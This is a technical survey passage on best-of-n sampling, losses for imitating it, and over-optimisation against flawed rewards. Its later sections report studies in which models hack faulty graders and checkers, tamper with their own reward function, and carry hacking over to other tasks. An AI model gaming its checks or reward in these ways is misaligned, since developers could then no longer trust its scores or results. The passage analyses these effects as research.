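If the rewards of reference samples are uniform between 0 and 1, each reward equals its quantile. The KL divergence of best-of-Poisson from the reference is then at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the optimal tilted distribution with the same mean reward. For ordinary best-of-n, the gap is about 0.02 nats at n = 2 or n = 4.

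Khalaf and colleagues describe best-of-Poisson as a training-free approximation to RLHF, and say that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality because one can transform any reward to be uniform. The transformation preserves the ranking, so it doesn't change which response best-of-n or best-of-Poisson returns, but it does change π*, which depends on the sizes of the rewards. Best-of-Poisson therefore closely approximates the policy with the best win rate, but it approximates the optimum for the original reward only if that reward was already roughly uniform.

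## Fine-tuning a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n samples n responses for every answer a user sees. To avoid this extra sampling, a developer can train the model until a single sample from it follows the best-of-n distribution, π_n. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning in general as moving computation from inference into training. Drawing eight responses to each of 100,000 training prompts takes 800,000 samples. If the trained model then gives one response where the original gave eight, it saves seven samples per answer and makes up for the 800,000 after about 114,000 answers, not counting the computation used in the training steps.

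Researchers have proposed several losses for training a model to imitate best-of-n. These losses have roughly the same target, so comparing them shows how much the fitting method matters. A model that matched best-of-8 perfectly would beat the reference model 88.9% of the time, whichever loss was used to train it.

### Supervised training on the winners

The simplest loss is the ordinary supervised one on the winning samples:

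−E_{π_n}[ log π(y) ]

Supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n samples is a forward KL fit to the best-of-n distribution π_n, and RAFT uses it by default. It doesn't involve estimating probabilities or quantiles, but each training example requires generating n samples.

Gui and colleagues tested this loss by training Pythia-2.8B to write single replies to dialogues from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data set and to summarise Reddit posts. They used an existing reward model to pick the best of eight samples for each prompt and later to score the trained models. Training on the best samples improved only marginally on the reference model. Since the loss is correct in theory, Gui and colleagues attribute the small improvement to its inefficient use of data.

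One likely reason is that the target differs little from the starting point. The divergence of best-of-8 from the reference model is at most 1.20 nats per response, so even perfect training would lower the average loss on a winning response by no more than 1.20 nats. The total loss on a hundred-token response can easily be a hundred nats, most of it from details of wording unrelated to winning.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, saw a different failure in a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews. They tried values of n from 10 to 600, and supervised training on the winners moved the model too far from the reference model for the reward it gained. Overfitting could explain this, because memorising individual texts raises the divergence without teaching the model why they scored highest.

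### Variational best-of-n

Amini and colleagues minimise the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π_n), which means maximising

E_π[ log π_n(y) − log π(y) ]

The samples now come from the policy, and the gradient is a policy gradient with the bracketed difference as the reward. Sessa and colleagues prove that this gradient is n − 1 times that of the KL-regularised objective with the log-quantile reward and β = 1/(n−1). Amini and colleagues could therefore train with PPO, as in standard RLHF.

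Training requires an estimate of log π_n(y), which depends on the share of reference samples that score below y. For each prompt, Amini and colleagues draw M responses from the reference model before training and count the ones that score lower. Because n appears only in the loss, raising it takes no extra samples. But estimation errors matter more as n grows, because the loss multiplies the logarithm of the share by about n − 1. The errors are worst for low-scoring responses. If 1% of reference samples score below y, there is a 13% chance that none of 200 samples will. The estimated share is then zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity.

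A statistical test could not distinguish estimates made with M = 250 from those made with M = 600 on any of 5,000 prompts. The test is easy to pass, though, since estimates from only five samples passed it on 94% of the prompts. Training provides better evidence. At n = 10, a model trained with M = 32 performed competitively with models trained with larger M, and drawing its samples took ten minutes on one GPU.

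Amini and colleagues also derive a simpler objective that is never higher than the full one:

(n − 1) · E_π[ log F⁻(y) ] − KL(π‖π0)

where F⁻(y) is the share of reference samples that score strictly below y. In their film-review experiment the two objectives gave very similar results, as one would expect when every response is rare. With few possible responses they can differ a lot. In the four-answer example at n = 4, the simpler objective is highest at 0, 0.24, 0.49 and 0.27, whereas best-of-4 gives 0.06, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.19. No answer is worse than A, so log F⁻(A) is minus infinity and the simpler objective excludes A completely.

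### BOND: a mixture of both directions

BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, minimises a weighted sum of the two divergences:

(1 − λ) · KL(π_n‖π) + λ · KL(π‖π_n)

Setting λ to 0 gives supervised training on the winners, and setting it to 1 gives the variational loss. For values in between, each update combines a supervised gradient on winners from the reference model with a policy gradient on the policy's own samples, so training needs both winners and quantile estimates.

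The forward and reverse fits initially move the scores in noticeably different directions. In the four-answer example with best-of-4 as the target, the forward fit first changes the scores of A, B, C and D in proportion to −0.44, +0.05, +0.25 and +0.14, while the reverse fit changes them in proportion to −0.65, +0.28, +0.27 and +0.10. The reverse fit lowers A's score more and gives B much more of the probability that A loses, although both fits end at the same distribution if training runs long enough.

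Sessa and colleagues compared λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 on XSum, a data set of news articles with short summaries. The reference model was a fine-tuned T5, and the reward came from another T5 model that classifies whether a summary follows from its article. They set n = 8 and estimated quantiles from 16 samples per prompt. The even mixture (λ = 0.5) reduced both divergences, combining the strengths of the single losses. It raised the average log-quantile of the summaries about as much as the reverse fit did, and more than the forward fit did. Results were similar at n = 4 and n = 16.

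The target was the same in all these runs, so the choice of loss affected how close training came to it. However, measuring by log-quantile favours the reverse fit, because the log-quantile is the main term of that fit's reward. The runs also differ in where their samples come from, since the forward fit learns only from the reference model's responses. The experiment can't separate the effect of the sample source from the effect of the direction of the divergence.

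### BoNBoN: learning from the worst sample too

Best-of-n discards n − 1 samples for every one it returns. BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, also uses the worst of them. Let g(y) = log(π(y)/π0(y)), the amount by which training has raised a response's log-probability. The method adds a contrastive loss to the supervised one:

E[ ( g(best) − g(worst) − c )² ],  with c = (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1))

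The constant c is how much more, on average, best-of-n raises the log-probability of the best of n samples than that of the worst. If rewards are continuous, best-of-n raises the log-probability of a response at quantile u by log n + (n−1)·log u. The average of log u is −1/n for the best of n samples and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, and c is the difference between these averages multiplied by n−1. It equals 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and 18.2 for n = 8. The developer doesn't need to estimate quantiles or choose a KL coefficient.

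As long as the gap is below c, each gradient step raises the probability of the best response and lowers that of the worst. This resembles supervised training with one positive and one negative example, except that the updates reverse direction once the gap exceeds c. The signal is much larger than in training on winners alone. At n = 8, winners account for 1.2 of the 18.2 nats and losers for the other 17.

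With the contrastive loss alone, a model can widen the gap between the best and worst responses by lowering the probability of both, as long as the probability of the worst falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the probability then tended to move to very long responses. Adding the supervised loss prevents this by keeping the best responses probable. They gave the supervised loss a weight of only 0.005, which made the two losses contribute about equally.

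On the dialogue task, BoNBoN with n = 8 beat the reference model about 85% of the time, close to the theoretical 88.9%. Two other contrastive methods, DPO and IPO, could match its win rate, but their responses were then much longer, sometimes nearly twice as long. BoNBoN also did far better than IPO trained on the same best and worst samples, at every IPO coefficient tested, which supports combining the losses.

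The supervised part of the loss targets the best-of-n policy, but the contrastive part matches only the average gap, although Gui and colleagues state that both parts target the policy. Under best-of-4 in the running example, the gap is 2.2 nats between B and A and 3.4 between D and A, while the squared loss pulls every gap towards the same number. The correct average gap for this example is 2.5 nats; the formula gives 5.5 because it assumes that every response is rare. Even with the correct value, the contrastive loss alone is lowest at probabilities of 0.08, 0.44, 0.35 and 0.13. BoNBoN's target therefore differs slightly from that of plain training on winners, so its advantage does not come purely from fitting the same target better.

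### Comparison with standard KL-penalised training

Amini and colleagues compared their method with PPO on the usual reward and KL penalty. Both used the same training algorithm, so the comparison mainly varies the target. They trained the GPT-2 film-review model, using a classifier to reward positive sentiment. Each method had 32 or 33 runs with different strengths and random seeds. They then counted how many of each method's runs were not beaten on both reward and divergence by any other run.

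| Method | Share of best trade-offs, win rate and KL | Share of best trade-offs, mean reward and KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

The win-rate results roughly match the theory, since best-of-n is almost optimal for win rate and a tilt by the raw reward is not. The mean-reward results are more surprising, because a tilted distribution has the highest possible mean reward for its divergence. If the PPO runs had been trained perfectly, the variational method would have had a share only in the gaps between their values of β. Its share of 50% suggests that many PPO runs stopped well short of their optimum. Part of the result may be due to easier optimisation, since the variational reward depends only on rank and, as Amini and colleagues note, reinforcement learning is notoriously sensitive to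 the scale of rewards.

BoNBoN's poor performance contrasts with the results of Gui and colleagues, who used n only up to 8. Amini and colleagues used n up to 512, where c is about 3,500 nats. The model probably can't produce a gap that large between two short reviews, and training it towards one could easily damage it.

In a second experiment, Amini and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a larger reward model not used in training. The variational method clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but the two performed about equally at 0.75 and 1. Actual best-of-n sampling did better than every trained model at all four temperatures. However, the values of β and n in this comparison may not have matched. Amini and colleagues treated β = 0.05 as equivalent to n = 100, but their own conversion, n = 1/β + 1, gives n = 21.

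### Repeated rounds and a moving anchor

When n is large, drawing each winner takes many samples, and errors in the estimated quantiles matter more. Sessa and colleagues avoid both problems by training in rounds. Best-of-n applied twice is best-of-n², so M rounds target best-of-n^M of the original model. Ten rounds with n = 2 therefore target best-of-1,024, but each winner takes only two samples. The samples come from a model they call the anchor, which starts as the reference model. After each round, the newly trained policy replaces it.

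Effective n then grows as long as training continues. In the four-answer example, six rounds of perfectly imitating best-of-2 give D a probability of 96%. As with repeated reward-weighted regression, the model stops changing only when it always gives the best response, and the developer controls drift by choosing when to stop training.

On XSum, the reward from BOND with a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16 levelled off, soonest for the smallest n. With a moving anchor and n = 2 or 4, the reward kept rising. The trade-off between log-quantile and divergence was essentially the same in both cases, so moving the anchor saved samples without an obvious loss of quality.

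The practical version, J-BOND, uses three samples per prompt, one from the policy and two from the anchor. Its supervised part trains on the better anchor sample. Its policy-gradient part gives the policy's sample a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, if it is worse than both anchor samples, and zero otherwise. A median response is worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, which is exactly the logarithm of its quantile, ½. After each step, J-BOND moves the anchor's weights slightly towards the policy's.

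Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on Google's open model Gemma 7B, using conversational prompts. They ran REINFORCE with a KL penalty at four values of β from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward for a given divergence than any of these runs, and its divergence grew linearly during training. Linear growth is expected in theory for repeated best-of-2, because each doubling of n adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence once n is large.

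The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the best-of-n target. When Sessa and colleagues replaced the gradual anchor updates with a full update every 50 steps, the reward rose just as fast, but the divergence was much higher. Some of the advantage therefore comes from updating the anchor gradually.

Google used J-BOND to fine-tune three released models: Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement-learning phase of Gemma 3 used improved versions of BOND and of two methods that average the weights of several reward models or policies. The rewards came from human feedback, code execution and mathematics problems with known answers.

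### Training a model for use with best-of-k

If a program will draw k responses at use and return the best, a developer can train the model to make that best response as good as possible. The objective, max@k, is the expected highest reward among k samples from the trained model. With right-or-wrong rewards, it is pass@k. Imitation instead aims to match best-of-n of the reference model with one sample. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) treats max@k as one case of a general objective in which a utility function scores a whole set of responses. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* traces max@k to earlier work outside language modelling, in which Koyamada and colleagues optimised the best of several attempts in a simulator that they could reset.

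In max@k training, a response's credit is its expected improvement over the best of the k − 1 others. For the four-answer reference model at k = 4, this credit is 0 for A, 0.13 for B, 0.64 for C and 1.49 for D. B's credit is below the average of 0.21, so the first gradient step lowers the probability of B. Imitating best-of-4 raises it at first, because best-of-4 returns B more often than the reference model does. Imitation ends with a model that returns D 19% of the time, whereas max@4 training without a KL penalty ends with one that always returns D, as ordinary reward maximisation does.

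The benefit of max@k has to come from uncertainty or from the course of training. In the earlier example of a model that cannot tell two prompts apart, always giving the more common prompt's answer maximises pass@1. To maximise pass@2, the model should give that answer 60% of the time and the other answer 40% of the time, which raises the share of prompts solved within two attempts from 60% to 76%.

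*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* cites an objection by Yu, who shows that on any single prompt the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction. Yu concludes that it is better to keep pass@k as a measure of performance and encourage exploration in other ways. This observation about gradients is correct for right-or-wrong rewards, where k changes only how much each prompt counts. With graded rewards, k also changes the balance between responses to the same prompt, as the credits for B, C and D show.

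*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two aims directly, using versions of Gemma 2B trained on competition mathematics from the MATH data set and tested with best-of-n. Supervised training on the best of 16 samples improved on the base model, but reinforcement learning that used best-of-n during training did better. Some of that difference may be due to the use of reinforcement learning instead of supervised training, rather than to the different aim.

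Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, adapted max@k training so that each batch could be used for several updates. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for one pass through 2,490 programming problems from CodeContests, drawing eight samples per problem and using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The table gives the average reward of one sample and of the best of 128, on held-out CodeContests problems and on LiveCodeBench.

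| Training | CodeContests, 1 sample | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, 1 sample | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary, one update per batch | 0.397 | 0.688 | 0.339 | 0.586 |
| Ordinary, three updates per batch | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary, three updates, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
| max@k, three updates per batch | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

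Bagirov and colleagues report that their method beat the other max@k methods they tested by a statistically significant margin on four of five benchmarks at 128 samples. With the same number of updates, it scored only 0.017 higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on CodeContests and 0.008 higher on LiveCodeBench at 128 samples, and it scored lower with a single sample. Four passes of ordinary training also scored higher on LiveCodeBench at 128 samples than one pass of max@k training.

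## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against a flawed reward

In practice, the reward r is a proxy for what the developer wants, such as a reward model trained on a limited set of human choices, or a checker that accepts some wrong answers. Raising the proxy reward usually improves true quality at first but may later reduce it, which researchers call over-optimisation. They usually call it reward hacking when a model scores well by using a particular loophole. The equivalence results concern only the proxy, so two methods with nearly the same optimum could still harm true quality by different amounts.

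Suppose the reward model overrates D in the four-answer example, giving it a reward of 3 when its true quality is 0. The rewards of A, B and C are correct. The reference model then has a true quality of 0.60.

| Policy | Measured reward | KL(π‖π0) | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, β = 2 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 0.60 |
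| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 2.94 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| Best-of-2 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| Best-of-16 | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| Best-of-64 | 2.96 | 2.79 | 0.08 |

True quality rises and then falls under both methods. Best-of-4 and the tilted distribution for β = 1 have similar measured rewards and divergences but quite different true quality. Best-of-4 returns D less often (19% against 29%) because it depends only on the order of the rewards, not on how large D's inflated reward is. This fits the conjecture by Sessa and colleagues that ignoring the sizes of rewards makes best-of-n more robust. But the advantage depends on which answer has the wrong reward. If B were the worthless answer and D deserved its reward, best-of-4 would have a true quality of 1.37 and the tilted distribution 1.53.

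Both methods keep the reference odds between responses with equal reward, so the average true quality of their outputs depends only on how they spread probability over reward levels and on the average true quality at each level. A trained network can also change the odds within a level.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

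Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π0). The gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

PPO: d · (α − β·log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the data, so this β is not the strength of a KL penalty. With a larger β, the proxy's flaws cancel the early gains sooner. According to the first formula, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. Under PPO, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The PPO formula cannot hold close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

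Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. For PPO, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxies grew. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

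These are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look different. When the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best-of-10 answer was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Its best-of-100 answer described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Its best-of-30,000 answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

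Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the average mainly to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. Random noise in the proxy does not explain it. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra unit of proxy score raises expected quality by the share of the proxy's variance that comes from quality, so expected quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues also warn that people may differ from the gold model in ways this experiment could not detect, since reward models may share mistakes.

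### Why PPO used more KL

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to fall from it. The KL of best-of-n grows only with log n, whereas in PPO without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL. PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold score early on, but reached a higher peak gold score.

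This is consistent with the theorems. For any given KL, the tilted distribution has at least as high a proxy reward as best-of-n, so training that reached the KL-regularised optimum should need no more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. The main PPO runs, however, had no KL penalty. PPO's clipping slowed the drift from the original model, but the policies along the way need not have been optimal for their KL, and the large KL is evidence that they were not.

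A policy's KL can also increase through changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose each of the four answers has two equally likely and equally good wordings. A policy that always picks the first wording has 0.69 nats more KL than one that uses both equally, with the same proxy reward and the same true quality. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking never increases KL in this way, but training a network easily can.

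In separate runs, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not change the gold score at that KL, so it acted like stopping the run earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A more recent result on coding tasks supports the same conclusion. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained with GRPO exploited a faulty grader in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but largely by preventing useful learning, since accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model. The paper's method trains the model under a task-specific prompt while keeping its behaviour under a default prompt close to the original. Hacking fell to almost zero and most of the accuracy gain remained, so the amount of change mattered less here than the prompt under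 which it was allowed.

### What a KL budget can compare

Within one method and set-up, KL is a useful measure of how hard a developer has optimised. The two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL, so a peak found in one run could help a developer decide when to stop the next. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A best-of-n policy and a PPO policy that are both ten nats from the reference model may have been optimised for reward to very different degrees.

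Whatever the training method, a policy's KL from the reference model limits how often it can show a given behaviour. If the reference model shows some behaviour 0.1% of the time, a policy within 1 nat of it can show that behaviour at most about 22% of the time, because raising the rate that far already takes the full nat. At log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, the policy could show the behaviour every time. A small KL therefore rules out frequent hacking of a kind that was rare in the reference model, but a policy can have a large KL without any hacking.

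### Finding the peak and softening the selection

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-n and several related methods, expected true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, it has a single peak that a developer can look for.

They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose responses are good if their proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good response 40% of the time at n = 1, 60% at n = 3, 1% at n = 100 and almost always at n = 100,000. As n grows, this rate rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if average true quality, as a function of the proxy score, has at most one turning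 point.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of responses with both proxy scores and trusted scores, for example from a more expensive judge, and finds the n at which expected true quality stops rising. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which favours high rewards without always taking the highest. In one simulation, the proxy was right except on its top-scoring 5% of responses, where a higher proxy score meant lower quality. Tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. The method requires trusted scores, and a developer with many of them could also use them to improve the proxy.

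Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, explain why softening can help. For rewards between 0 and r_max, they prove that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference model is at most

log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−r_max/β)) )

With n = 4, r_max = 3 and β = 1, this is 1.25 nats, compared with log 4, or 1.39, as β approaches zero. They also bound the regret, the shortfall in true reward from the best possible policy. One term of the bound shrinks as β falls, because sharper selection gets closer to the highest reward. Another grows, because it contains an average of the squared proxy errors that gives more weight to the largest errors as β falls. With an accurate proxy, the bound is lowest for ordinary best-of-n, and with a poor one it can be lowest at some intermediate β. A smaller upper bound on regret does not prove that the regret itself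 is smaller, but their experiment agreed with the bound. With a weak reward model, the quality of a 1-billion-parameter model's selected answers fell at large n, and softening the selection reduced the decline.

The benefit of soft selection can be small. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot policy completed its task safely 43.8% of the time without selection. Soft selection among 75 candidates raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points at good settings. Very soft selection lost most of the gain, and no single setting was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every kind of scoring error.

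### Coverage of good responses

Some of the damage is unavoidable, whichever method a developer uses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on samples from the reference model. They then take a good policy q and ask how close a method can come to its true reward when it sees only the reference model's samples, their probabilities and their proxy scores. The answer depends on the coverage coefficient

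C = E_q[ q(y)/π0(y) ]

C is 1 if q is the reference model, and 20 if q always gives the same response, which the reference model produces 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that for every method there are cases where the shortfall is at least ¼·√(C·ε²). If the reference model rarely produces the good responses, the proxy can be badly wrong about them without much effect on its average error.

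For best-of-n, leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most

r_max · C · log(r_max/ε) / n + √(n·ε²)

The first term falls with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as probable, so the mean squared error on its outputs can be up to n·ε². Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the damage does grow this way. Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3). With ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-n does much better if q never makes a response much more probable than the reference model does.

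Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in probability much more heavily. Its optimum is

π(y) = π0(y) · max( 0, (r(y) − λ)/β )

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight on a response grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. With a suitable β, this distribution matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, whereas the tilted distribution can fail to do so at every β. Huang and colleagues sample from it by rejection sampling. Since β controls the caution and n only the computation, drawing more samples cannot push the result below the guaranteed level.

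One round of reward-weighted regression with linear weights has exactly this target. In the four-answer example, weights of r correspond to λ = 0 and β = 0.75, and weights of r + 1 correspond to λ = −1 and β = 1.75. If D is overrated, the policy with weights of r has a true quality of 1.20, while no tilted distribution exceeds 0.89. Later rounds sharpen the target again and lose this protection.

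Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the small model Phi-3-Mini with a budget of 8,192 samples per problem. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to drawing a single sample.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
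| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Only the difference in the first row is clear. The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, which used the best β for each case, while best-of-n always used the maximum n. With the better reward models, even thousands of samples did no visible harm.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises the chi-squared method as too conservative because it can reject unusual but better responses. The paper instead trains a predictor of the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and lowers a response's score when the prediction fails. On GSM8K, accuracy with this method kept rising as n increased, while accuracy with ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell.

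### Errors with heavy tails

The coverage results assume bounded rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Under such a reward, a policy can gain an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

Suppose a fraction 1/t³ of the reference model's responses have a proxy reward above t. A policy that behaves like the reference model 99% of the time, and otherwise picks responses with rewards above 1,000, raises the mean reward by about 10 units or more with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. A policy that picks responses with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, also raises the mean by about 10 units or more, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed, raising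 the mean by 10 standard deviations would require 50 nats. When the extreme rewards are errors, these policies hardly change true quality, because they nearly always behave like the reference model.

No choice of β solves this. With an unbounded heavy-tailed reward, Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist. A real model has finitely many possible responses, which keeps Z finite, but a few huge errors could still dominate the optimum.

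Filtering has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues model the proxy as true quality plus an independent error and keep only responses that score above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the kept responses returns to that of the reference model as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. Best-of-n with a very large n also selects extreme proxy scores, so its average quality should depend on the tails in the same way.

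Current reward models do not seem to have heavy tails. One 7-billion-parameter reward model gave approximately normally distributed rewards to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. An automated search for extreme inputs found a text that scored 1.9 points above average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by 0.02. Kwa and colleagues expect the problem to matter more for rewards such as trading profits.

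Because light-tailed independent errors do not cause over-optimisation in their theory, Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues observed to errors that depend on quality. One of their examples shows how little dependence is needed. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy has errors, with standard deviation 2, only for responses whose quality is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet at high thresholds nearly all the kept responses are mediocre ones with large errors, and average quality approaches 1 as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it is 1 because the better responses in that range pass the threshold more easily. If all responses had such errors, average quality would keep rising with the threshold.

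### Filtered fine-tuning on a faulty checker

Like reinforcement learning, supervised training on filtered outputs can make reward hacks more common, because the model learns to imitate whatever passed the filter. Suppose a checker accepts C, which is correct, and D, which is a hack. Filtering raises the probability of C from 0.15 to 0.75 and that of D from 0.05 to 0.25, so both become five times as common.

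A single round multiplies a response's probability by at most one over the pass rate. If half of all responses to a prompt pass and 1% are hacks that pass, the hacks' share rises to 2%. A KL-regularised optimum has the same limit because it also keeps the reference odds between accepted responses. Policy-gradient training without a KL penalty has no such limit, because every division of probability between C and D has the same expected reward.

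Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how that division changes during policy-gradient training with a checker that accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones. They derive an exact condition for the share of hacks among accepted responses to grow. If each of the four answers has its own adjustable score, the share grows only when hacks already make up more than half of accepted responses. From a starting share of 25%, training would therefore favour C. In a neural network, hacks can spread from a minority, because changes that raise the probability of correct responses relative to rejected ones may raise the probability of hacks even more.

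In Moya and colleagues' experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell. Suppose instead that a checker accepts 70% of the responses to a prompt, including the 30% that are correct. Most accepted responses are then hacks, but a perfect fit to one round of filtered samples would still raise correctness from 30% to 43%. A KL-regularised policy would approach the same figure as β approached zero, so the protection comes from keeping the original odds among accepted responses, not from the supervised loss. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect hacks from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Filtering uses the same information, so the same argument applies to it.

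Later rounds weaken the protection that limited sampling gives against rare hacks. A hack with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, but a run that draws a million samples will produce it about 100 times. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) applied repeated filtered fine-tuning to a series of tasks that a model could game. With one attempt per sample, the model never went on to tamper with its own reward function. When it could reflect and try again before filtering, it tampered in two of three runs, though rarely.

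*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) comes closest to testing both methods in one faulty environment. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with loopholes, stopped before hacking became dominant, and then fine-tuned them on samples that had passed the faulty check. On one task, fine-tuning on a random selection of these samples lowered true accuracy from 19.6% to 15.9%. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, using the models' gradients to remove likely hacks gave 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for random selection. Filtered fine-tuning can thus make a partly corrupted model worse, and the outcome depends on which samples are kept.

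A few hacks in the training data may be enough to teach a model to hack. *Countdown-Code* reports that models learned to hack from supervised data in which only 1% of the examples were hacks. Removing every hack may not prevent this. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post from August 2025, fine-tuning on samples without a single hack still increased hacking. The set-up was unusual: the model was trained to reproduce, without a certain prompt, responses it had written with that prompt. In a later check of the reasoning in those responses, half mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The model was learning to imitate this reasoning as well as the hack-free answers.

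Hacking learned through supervised training can also spread to other tasks. After fine-tuning on harmless hacks, the model in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* tried to hack 94% of its chess games. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and found hacking harder to produce by reinforcement learning than expected. Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to hack unless they were prompted to do so. After supervised fine-tuning on hacks, the GPT-OSS models hacked new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did, so the choice of model may matter as much as the training method.

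Other experiments support the usual worry about reinforcement learning. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a chart question-answering model trained with a reward for format alone. Its reward rose to 4.7 times that of the supervised model it started from, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. The supervised model had not been filtered by that reward, so the comparison does not show that filtering would have avoided the problem.

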